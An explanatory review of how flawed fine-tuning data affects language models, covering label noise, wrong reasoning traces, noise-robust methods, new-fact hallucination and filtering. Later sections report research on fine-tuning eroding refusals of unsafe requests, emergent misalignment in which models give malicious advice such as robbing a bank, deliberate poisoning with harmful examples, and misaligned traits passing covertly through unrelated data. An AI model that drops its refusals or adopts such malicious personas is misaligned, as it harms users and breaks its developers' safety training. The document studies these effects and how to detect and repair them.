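The larger gap is that the ratings cover only the prompts. A maths prompt rated "excellent" is a clear question, but the solution that follows it may still be wrong. The judge also rates each example separately, so it can't detect contradictions between examples, duplicates, or examples taken from a benchmark. An audit like this can find unclear requests, but it can't estimate how many of the million responses are false.

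### Why a wrong answer should do more harm than a typing error

A wrong label can produce a much larger gradient than a correct one. For example, a model that classifies reviews with one token, "positive" or "negative", might already give the true label a probability of 0.95. If the example is labelled correctly, the slope of the loss with respect to the true label's score is 0.95 − 1, or −0.05, so training raises that score slightly. If the label is flipped, the slope is +0.95, so training lowers the score, with a gradient 19 times as large in magnitude. This ratio grows as the model improves.

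If a share f of the labels is flipped at random, the average slope is

(1 − f)(p − 1) + f·p = p − (1 − f)

where p is the probability of the true label. It reaches zero at p = 1 − f. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, training pulls the model's confidence in the true label down to 0.60.

A typo in the input doesn't change the target response, so training on a review that calls the "fodo" terrible still pushes the model towards "negative". Base models have also been trained on a lot of misspelt text.

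At p = 0.60 the true label is still the more probable one, so a model that always outputs its top choice should lose confidence but no accuracy, as long as fewer than half the labels are randomly flipped. Real runs can do worse because a model with millions of weights can memorise individual wrong labels, and because the wrong labels may not be random. If 60 per cent of the reviews that mention slow service have flipped labels, the model will learn the wrong rule for slow service, whatever the error rate across the whole dataset.

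### Flipped labels and typing errors in practice

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured the difference on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks were judging whether a review is positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. The translation training set had 20,000 examples and the other two had 10,000 each. Every test set had 1,000 clean examples.

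The researchers corrupted 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training data in one of three ways. The first was to replace the response with a flipped label, a random answer or an unrelated French sentence. The second was to put a one-character typing error into about 10 per cent of the input words, and the third was to put grammar errors, such as "the food were", into about 15 per cent of them. The next table gives some of the scores at 40 per cent corruption. Reviews are scored by accuracy, questions by word overlap with the correct answer, and translations by BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

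| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong responses | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.33 | 75.51 | 90.91 | 91.41 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.41 | 57.72 | 94.21 | 94.33 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.12 | 85.13 | 94.11 | 93.81 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.00 | 49.72 | 69.62 | 70.63 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.72 | 73.93 | 83.71 | 86.53 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.80 | 42.68 | 44.48 | 44.18 |
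| Translation, Llama-2 | 51.95 | 50.37 | 52.04 | 52.66 |

When 40 per cent of the labels in its fine-tuning data were wrong, Qwen2's score on reviews fell by almost 37 points from 94.41, leaving it below the 70.00 it had scored before any fine-tuning. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the score fell only to 90.71. Typing errors in 40 per cent of the reviews lowered it by 0.2 points.

Accuracy probably fell so far partly because the flips were not random. Flipping fewer than half the labels at random should leave the top choice correct. An appendix compares two ways of choosing which labels to flip for GPT-2. With 40 per cent flipped, accuracy was 82.3 when the examples were chosen at random and 75.5 when they were the ones with most influence on the model. GPT-2's score in the main results matches the second figure. If the researchers chose Qwen2's flips the same way, its fall to 57.72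 is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary careless labelling.

Careless labeling errors tend to follow patterns. People mislabel sarcastic reviews more often than plain ones, and they tend to give them the same wrong label. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites 2022 work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that BERT, an earlier language model, coped well with artificial random label errors but did substantially worse with realistic ones, which are more likely on some examples than others.

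Translation held up surprisingly well, with both larger models losing only about two points when 40 per cent of their French sentences were unrelated to the English. This may be partly because unrelated sentences push the model towards many different outputs, while flipped labels all push it towards the same wrong word. That can't be the whole explanation, because random wrong answers to questions should vary too, and they lowered Qwen2's score by 18 points.

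The Llama-2 results are irregular. Its accuracy on reviews was 91.62, 95.12 and 85.13 as the share of flipped labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, and its question-answering score was 79.00, 52.2 and 73.93. When the researchers repeated the review run at 40 per cent with three other seeds, they got 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2, although the matching clean runs all scored between 94.0 and 94.5. Any single Llama-2 score at this noise level therefore says little about the next run. It also casts doubt on the small gains from typing and grammar errors, which the abstract describes as a mild benefit. Most of them are under three points, and the main results don't average over repeated runs. (GPT-2's question-answering score jumps from 34.93 to 43.97 between 30 and 40 per cent typing errors, which looks like a fluke or a mistake.)

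The amounts of noise weren't equal either. A wrong label removes everything the model could have learned from an example, while typing errors in a tenth of the words in 40 per cent of the examples affect about one input word in 25. The comparison supports the ranking that the loss function predicts, but the size of the gap depends partly on these choices.

LoRA did not protect the model from wrong labels in this study. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9 with LoRA and 75.5 with full fine-tuning. Earlier work had found LoRA more resistant to wrong labels than full fine-tuning, supposedly because its small matrices can memorise less.

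The researchers also compared the models' internal representations, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. Clean runs with different seeds scored at least 0.89 against each other, while the noisy runs they checked scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against clean ones. The differences were generally larger in the later layers, which hold more information about the task, and they appeared even for test examples where the model's answer had not changed. Their practical effect is unclear, since a different arrangement can work equally well.

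All three models are old and small by 2026 standards, and each run trained on a single narrow task. An instruction dataset mixes thousands of tasks, so a wrong answer to one question may have fewer related examples alongside it. None of these experiments measured how large that difference is.

### Training on deliberately damaged instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, used larger models and real instruction data. They combined Super-NaturalInstructions, Dolly and a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses into a set of 122,806 examples. They damaged the instructions in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples and left the inputs and responses unchanged. They removed stop words (such as "the" and "of") from one sixth of the damaged instructions. In the rest, they shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelt about a quarter of the words.

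They trained Qwen-2.5 models (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion) for one epoch each, using LoRA or a memory-saving version of it. They tested the models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard. The following scores are from runs in which every test instruction was damaged too.

| Model | MMLU, clean training | MMLU, damaged training | BIG-Bench Hard, clean training | BIG-Bench Hard, damaged training |
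|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Training on damaged instructions never lowered these scores, and in two cases it raised them by more than a point. On clean MMLU tests, Qwen 7B stayed at 74.3, Llama 8B rose from 65.8 to 66.0, and Llama 70B rose from 78.1 to 78.6. On clean BIG-Bench Hard tests, the two largest models lost 0.1 or 0.2 points. Even shuffling all the words in every instruction did no visible harm. A Llama 8B model trained on the GPT-4 version of Alpaca scored 60.9 on BIG-Bench Hard with the original instructions and 62.3 with the shuffled ones, a difference close to the margin of error.

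Alajrami and colleagues suggest that damaging the instructions works as regularisation, keeping the model from relying too much on particular wordings. For at least one model, the benefit appears more modest. Qwen 7B scored 54.9 on the fully damaged BIG-Bench Hard test before tuning, 50.6 after tuning on clean instructions and 53.8 after tuning on damaged ones. Damaged training therefore avoided most of the loss that clean training caused, but it didn't make the model more robust than it had been before tuning. Llama 70B did gain on MMLU, from 68.5 before tuning to 71.4 with clean instructions and 72.8 with damaged ones.

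The smaller differences may not be reliable. The researchers give standard deviations over three runs, but for clean MMLU tests these are 0.0 for every model. This suggests that they repeated the test but not the training, so the deviations would not include variation between training seeds. On a third benchmark, GSM8K, the untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9 with clean instructions, 12.5 when a quarter of them were damaged and 42.7 when all were. More damage shouldn't raise a score, so the GSM8K results are best set aside.

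The tests may also be poor at detecting harm from bad instructions. Each MMLU prompt included five worked questions, and each BIG-Bench Hard prompt included three, so the model could infer the task from these examples without using the instruction. Instruction tuning of any kind barely changed Qwen's clean MMLU scores. The experiment didn't test exact constraints, such as "answer in two paragraphs", where performance would depend much more on the instruction.

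In the paper's examples, Llama 70B, trained entirely on damaged instructions, could still pick the sentence with the correct adjective order when the question had spelling errors or no stop words. It failed when "following" replaced "correct", or when the words "sentence" and "order" were missing. Replacing or removing a word may leave the task unclear in a way that misspelling it does not.

### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

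Wrong answers may do less harm when they come at the end of long written-out solutions. Guha and colleagues found no clear benefit from removing doubtful answers for *OpenThoughts*, and the K2-Horizon team used both right and wrong demonstrations for most of its final stage. Other researchers have tested this directly.

In early 2025, Dacheng Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 long solutions to maths and coding problems. When they trained only on solutions with incorrect final answers, accuracy was 3.2 per cent lower than with correct ones. Removing words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", also made little difference. Shuffling or deleting whole steps, so that one no longer followed from another, lowered accuracy much more.

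Later that year, Abhranil Chandra and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on solutions that stronger models had written and that all ended in a wrong answer. They found that this could work better than training on solutions written by people. They give two explanations. The first is that text written by a model is closer to what the model being trained would write itself; training on the human solutions also worked better after a model had paraphrased them. The second is that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many valid steps.

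The loss function makes the second explanation plausible. When a review is given a flipped label, that label is the entire response, so the error accounts for all of the loss. Solutions in the *Step 3.5 Flash* data average 8,300 tokens, and a ten-token final answer would be about 0.12 per cent of the tokens in the loss. Even if the reasoning goes wrong halfway, the thousands of tokens before that point still show how to set up the problem, try a method and check a result.

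The harm from errors also depends on what the model still has to learn. The Berkeley model already knew a lot of mathematics and had gone through instruction tuning. The 17,000 examples mostly taught it to work at length, which it could learn even from solutions that ended wrongly. If the aim is to teach a fact, a short label or the correct use of a tool, the error may be in the very thing the model is supposed to learn. The experiments show that a team with few checked solutions may lose more by throwing the rest away than by keeping them, but they don't show that wrong solutions are better than right ones on the same problems.

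### Training methods that tolerate errors

Stopping training early is the simplest protection against errors in the dataset. Models tend to learn the patterns that most examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so a model trained for less time learns fewer of the mistakes. Methods designed for noisy data instead try to reduce the influence of bad examples.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, deal with labels from several people of unequal skill. The usual approach is to pool the labels, or to take a majority vote. REALM keeps a record of who gave each label and learns a reliability value β for each person while it trains the model. It treats the chance that person i gives label y to question Q as

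P(y | Q, i) = βᵢ · p(y | Q) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

where p is the model's own probability for the label and K is the number of possible labels. In other words, the person either answers as the model would, with weight β, or guesses at random. The loss is the negative logarithm of this mixture.

Differentiating that loss shows what the method does. Each example's normal update shrinks by the factor

w = βp / (βp + (1 − β)/K)

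Suppose there are two possible labels and the model gives the one in the dataset a probability of 0.05. If the label comes from a person with β = 0.9, w is 0.47, and the example has about half its usual effect on training. If the person has β = 0.1, w is 0.01, and the example has almost no effect. People get a higher β when the model often assigns high probability to their labels, so nobody has to supply the correct answers.

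The researchers tested this on Flan-T5 models of 80 to 780 million parameters. Four of the datasets had labels from real annotators. In the setting shown here, the model had 250 million parameters and each item had only one label, so a majority vote was impossible.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | REALM |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages | 84.7 | 92.4 |
| Toxic comments on the same pages | 63.7 | 67.8 |
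| Sentences from film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1 | 62.5 |

The emotion labels came from trained raters of similar quality, which left REALM little to correct. For the other labels, the researchers built the pools from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels, so the gains are probably larger than they would be with an ordinary group of annotators. When every item kept all its labels, REALM still scored 93.5 on personal attacks, compared with 91.6 for the best alternative, a 1979 method that estimates each person's error rates before training.

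With simulated annotators on five question-answering datasets, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. The most dramatic result was on PIQA, a test of everyday physics with two choices per question, where the largest model scored 26.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 76.5 with REALM. In that comparison, one simulated annotator was right 90 per cent of the time and the other two only 10 per cent, so 63 per cent of the labels were wrong. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the two bad annotators were reliably giving the wrong answer, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them near-random. With two good annotators and one bad one, the gain on the same test was 2.6 points.

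The results also show that models trained with ordinary fine-tuning get worse as they memorise mistakes. On ARC, a set of school science questions, their accuracy fell from 42.3 to 40.1 when training ran five times as long, while accuracy with REALM held steady or improved.

REALM needs a fixed list of possible labels and a record of which annotator chose each label. It suits classification and multiple-choice questions, but not tasks such as writing an email or a computer program, which have no fixed list of answers. It also doesn't suit a dataset generated by one teacher model, which has only one annotator.

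RobustFT, which Luo and colleagues introduced in December 2024, also works on open-ended responses. It has language models answer each training prompt in more than one way, and treats the response in the dataset as suspect if it disagrees with theirs. For each suspect example, it shows the model similar examples that passed this check and has it generate a new response. It keeps the new responses in which the model was most confident. In Luo and colleagues' tests, with 30 to 70 per cent of the responses wrong, RobustFT did better than ordinary fine-tuning, and its advantage grew with the share of errors.

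The check depends on what the models learned in training. They will probably catch a response that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, because the correct answer, Canberra, appears often in their training data. On an obscure fact or a hard problem, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the method will then replace a correct response with an error.

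## Can fine-tuning on acceptable-looking examples spoil behaviour outside the task?

It can, and reviewing examples one at a time will not reliably prevent it. A reviewer can judge whether a response is correct and suits its prompt, but the effect on the model also depends on factors outside the example. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so an update that makes "Canberra" more likely after a question about Australia's capital also slightly changes its answers about other cities, or its response to a request for help with fraud. How much changes depends on what the model learned before. Training on a correct fact can therefore harm a model that had not already learned it, even if the same training would be harmless to one that had.

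### Facts the model did not know

Before 2024 several researchers had suggested that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out which facts the model had already learned, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and took 17 answers each time. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36 per cent of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, all with correct answers.

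The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing those facts from the data made almost no difference. Longer training made the model less accurate. With only unknown facts in the training set, its test score fell from 37.5 per cent at the best stopping point to 25.8 per cent after 50 epochs. On the questions the base model had answered most reliably, its score fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

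A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts the model has learned so far, and u is the same for unknown facts. For a set that is half known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives 40.6. Learning the unknown half as well lowers this to 36.4. The researchers observed a similar drop of about four points, from 43.0 to 38.8. The harm was smaller but still present on seven types of question absent from training.

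Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent, and more training no longer lowered it. But the model answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so out of every hundred it got 36 right instead of 43, and 22 wrong instead of 57.

That result came from one model and one kind of question. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data didn't include the unknown facts.

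They then tested whether the model was picking up a habit of guessing or whether the new facts were overwriting similar old ones. They invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random codes for names, and trained the model to say which country each was in. The model knew neither kind beforehand, so a habit of guessing should do equal harm in both cases. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the names were realistic and by 2.1 when they were codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. The much larger drop for realistic names is good evidence for overwriting.

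The proposed remedy, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalises the model being trained when its token probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the accuracy loss from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation. However, the standard run ended only 2.6 points below the base model, so the harm from real instruction data looks fairly modest, at least on this measure.

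Long answers are harder to study because one response can mix known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split OpenAssistant responses into single claims and tested whether Qwen3 4B could recall each one before tuning. They then varied the share of known claims in the training responses while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. Finally, they asked each tuned model to write 500 short biographies.

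| Known claims in training (%) | Correct claims (%) | Number of correct claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.8 | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0 | 39.1 | 3,680 | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was more accurate, but it refused to write 214 of the biographies and gave far fewer correct claims in total. Going from half unknown claims to all unknown made hardly any difference, which doesn't fit the straight line from 2024. (The responses also contained fewer claims on average as the known share fell, which the researchers did not control.)

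The refusal results also make the guessing explanation plausible again. Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet the model largely stopped refusing once the other responses included claims it didn't know. Kaplan and colleagues counted facts that a model had known and then lost, whereas Becker and colleagues asked about many people the model may never have known much about. Overwriting could therefore explain most of the first result, and guessing could explain most of the second.

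Fine-tuning on the dataset with fewer factual errors can produce a less accurate model. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers trained Mistral 7B either on Wikipedia text or on claims from its own text that its internal activations marked as probably true. The model's own text contained more errors, but after training on it, 76.6 per cent of the claims in new biographies were correct, against 54.9 per cent after training on Wikipedia. The filter was essential, since training on a random selection of the model's own claims gave only 53.4 per cent.

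### Refusals of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can undo part of this training even if none of the new examples concerns safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that after one epoch on Alpaca, the share of harmful responses to a set of unsafe requests rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly had a slightly smaller effect.

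Most such studies trained each model once. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated every run with five seeds. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly that included no safety-related questions, then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied a good deal between seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed.

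They then had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions and trained it on its own answers, again with five seeds. This did much less damage. With the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one epoch, though it ended a little less safe than it began. The questions and the training method had not changed, so the earlier harm must have come mainly from the datasets' original answers.

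The loss function suggests a reason. If a model samples responses y from its own probabilities p(y), the average gradient at the start of training is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

When a model is fine-tuned on its own answers, each example still changes the weights, but the changes cancel on average. The cancellation is exact only at the first step, and only if the answers were sampled from the model's unaltered distribution. Training on someone else's answers moves the model steadily towards the new text because the changes no longer cancel.

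A result from one small model is weak evidence for a general remedy. (The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which would have had less refusal training to lose.) Training a model on its own answers can also make it less safe. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own answers to harmless prompts. Randomly generated prompts did not have this effect, but prompts chosen for their effect on the model's gradients made it progressively less safe.

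Fine-tuning on very few acceptable-looking examples can spoil a model's behaviour outside the task. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random samples from Alpaca for five epochs. With 100 examples, full fine-tuning made only 25 weight updates.

| Training | Unsafe responses (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 75.4 | 55.0 |
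| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 |

Judging by the last column, full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model's general ability as well as its safety. MMLU questions have four options, so 28.0 is close to guessing, and these settings were evidently far too harsh for the model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because the model kept most of its general ability but still gave unsafe responses to nearly half the requests. A developer who tested only the new task and MMLU would probably have released it.

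Removing the riskiest examples helped only partly. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data, it still gave unsafe responses to 52.7 per cent of requests, compared with 76.2 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Content filters help even less because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, these examples contain nothing harmful to detect.

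The loss is easy to reverse, though. Ten examples of refusals brought unsafe responses back to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but no longer refuses them as a result. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of its original preference for refusing. Mixing safety examples into the training data worked less well in the 2023 study. Adding 250 lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses only from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better.

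Not every later study found lasting damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers. Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started. Some of the apparent harm was measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and the LLM judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. The choice of judge and test questions also changed the conclusions, and the prompt template can change them too.

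Someone can also add harmful examples to a dataset on purpose. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a small percentage of such examples made a model less safe.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material. The same code can therefore be harmful or harmless as training data depending on what the user asked for, so scanning the responses alone can't distinguish the two insecure-code datasets.

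In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model included robbing a bank among its ideas for making money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

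The OpenAI researchers explain this through characters the model learned from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad car advice makes the model more likely to write as the sort of character who would give it. The researchers broke the model's internal activations down into 2.1 million features and found one, which they call a "toxic persona", that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web text about villains and domination.

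*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tested GPT-4o fine-tuned with different shares of incorrect data and reports a dramatic drop in both task performance and safety at 10 per cent. Its conclusion puts the danger zone at 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data and calls models catastrophically unreliable once less than half the data is correct. OpenAI researchers also found that the amount of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers, and that activation of the toxic-persona feature sometimes rose before any misbehaviour appeared on the test questions.

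A 10 per cent limit can't apply to every kind of error. In the Self-Instruct data, 42 per cent of the responses were faulty, and GPT-3 still became much better at following instructions. The OpenAI experiments used deliberately wrong answers, written by a model and all in one field. With ordinary data written by people, the researchers saw broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Scattered honest mistakes are probably much less dangerous than consistently bad advice.

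*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) argues that the effect is also less common than early reports suggested. It appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. For models that developers can tune only through a company's interface, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment.

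Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, because Betley and colleagues saw a strong effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers count misaligned answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that results from the usual test depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the cut-off score, and that lost ability can be counted as misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tried cut-offs from 50 to 90 and found a different rate at each, although the change from before to after training kept the same pattern.

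Misalignment seems easier to repair afterwards than to prevent by diluting the flawed data. At OpenAI, training on 200 harmless examples after the insecure code fully suppressed the misalignment. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing ordinary chat data into the flawed data from the beginning helped only a little, and the misaligned behaviour persisted.

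### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that has no visible connection with the trait. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on only the responses that consisted of numbers in the right format. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. When the teacher was misaligned, the student became misaligned too, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

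Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when their starting weights differed. Their mathematical explanation is that if the two start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a shared start is necessary, because the student has to link the same odd patterns in the numbers to the same internal cause.

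*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts the earlier finding that hidden traits pass only between models with the same starting weights. It varied the models' starting weights, training text, text order, size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not need to share any of these. This matters for ordinary data generation, where the two models often differ. In the *OpenThoughts* experiments, for example, the main teacher had 32 billion parameters and the student 7 billion, so they could not have had the same starting weights. The new result means that such a student might still pick up hidden traits from its teacher.

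A small number of tokens carry the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer. This worked far better than deleting suspicious numbers, but it requires a second teacher without the trait, and so some idea of which trait to look for.

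The strength of the effect varies a lot from one animal to another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that students often become more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own.

### Which tests of the trained model catch these effects

Lost facts are the easiest problem to detect. A developer can pick questions that the model answers reliably before fine-tuning, keep them out of the training data and ask them again at each checkpoint. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers for their full procedure because they classified the whole dataset, but 500 test questions would need only 85,000. The test should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Otherwise, a model that refuses half the questions can appear to have become more truthful.

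Sending a model unsafe requests before and after training shows whether it has stopped refusing them. The test should also include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as the 250 in XSTest, because a few added safety examples could make a model refuse too much. Someone should also read a sample of the responses, given how the judge treated single letters. Small differences mean little without results from several seeds.

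Emergent misalignment shows up in answers to open-ended questions far from the training task, and few developers would think to ask these after tuning a model on car repair. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, *EMERGE*, measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. Testing intermediate checkpoints as well gives developers an earlier version to go back to.

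A subliminal trait is harder to detect because nobody knows which question to ask, but examining the model's internals may help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* compared a model's activations before and after training and gave the differences to an AI agent, which had to work out what the training had been for. The agent did better than the strongest baseline, which had 50 interactions to work with, even after the researchers mixed unrelated chat data into the training set. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* read a hidden trait from the student's LoRA matrices without access to the training data. In these experiments, the researchers knew what narrow change they had planted. An instruction dataset with a million examples changes a model in thousands of ways, and finding one unwanted trait among them is likely to be much harder.

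## Does filtering a dataset work better than taking a random sample of it?

On large, mixed data pools, most of the automatic filters that researchers have tested did no better than a random sample of the same size, and some did clearly worse. The main exception is filtering for data that resembles a known target task. The belief that a small, selected dataset beats a large one comes mostly from two results published in 2023.

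### LIMA and AlpaGasus

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots, and judged them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and as Google Bard's in 58 per cent. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

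The researchers explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from next-token training, and fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a thousand good examples of the style should be enough.

The evaluation has several weaknesses. The 43 per cent includes ties. The authors wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and although separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, they acknowledge significant contact between the two. They also picked the final checkpoint by hand. Above all, people wrote nearly all of LIMA's text. It isn't a filtered version of Alpaca, so the comparison changes the source of the data as well as the amount.

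In a smaller but more direct test of filtering, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, either filtered or unfiltered, and had ChatGPT grade its responses from 1 to 6. The model scored half a point higher when trained on the filtered examples. But the filter rejected answers that were under 1,200 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers, so it may have improved length and style more than correctness. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data didn't raise the score.

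Preference judgements can also hide wrong answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), researchers trained one model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 maths examples, then had GPT-4o compare their responses to GSM8K problems. The LIMA model won more of the comparisons even though it got a significant number of the problems wrong.

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced hand-picking with an LLM judge. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. Ratings came in half-point steps, and about 39,000 examples scored at least 4.0, so most of the rejected examples scored 4.0, which is not a bad rating.

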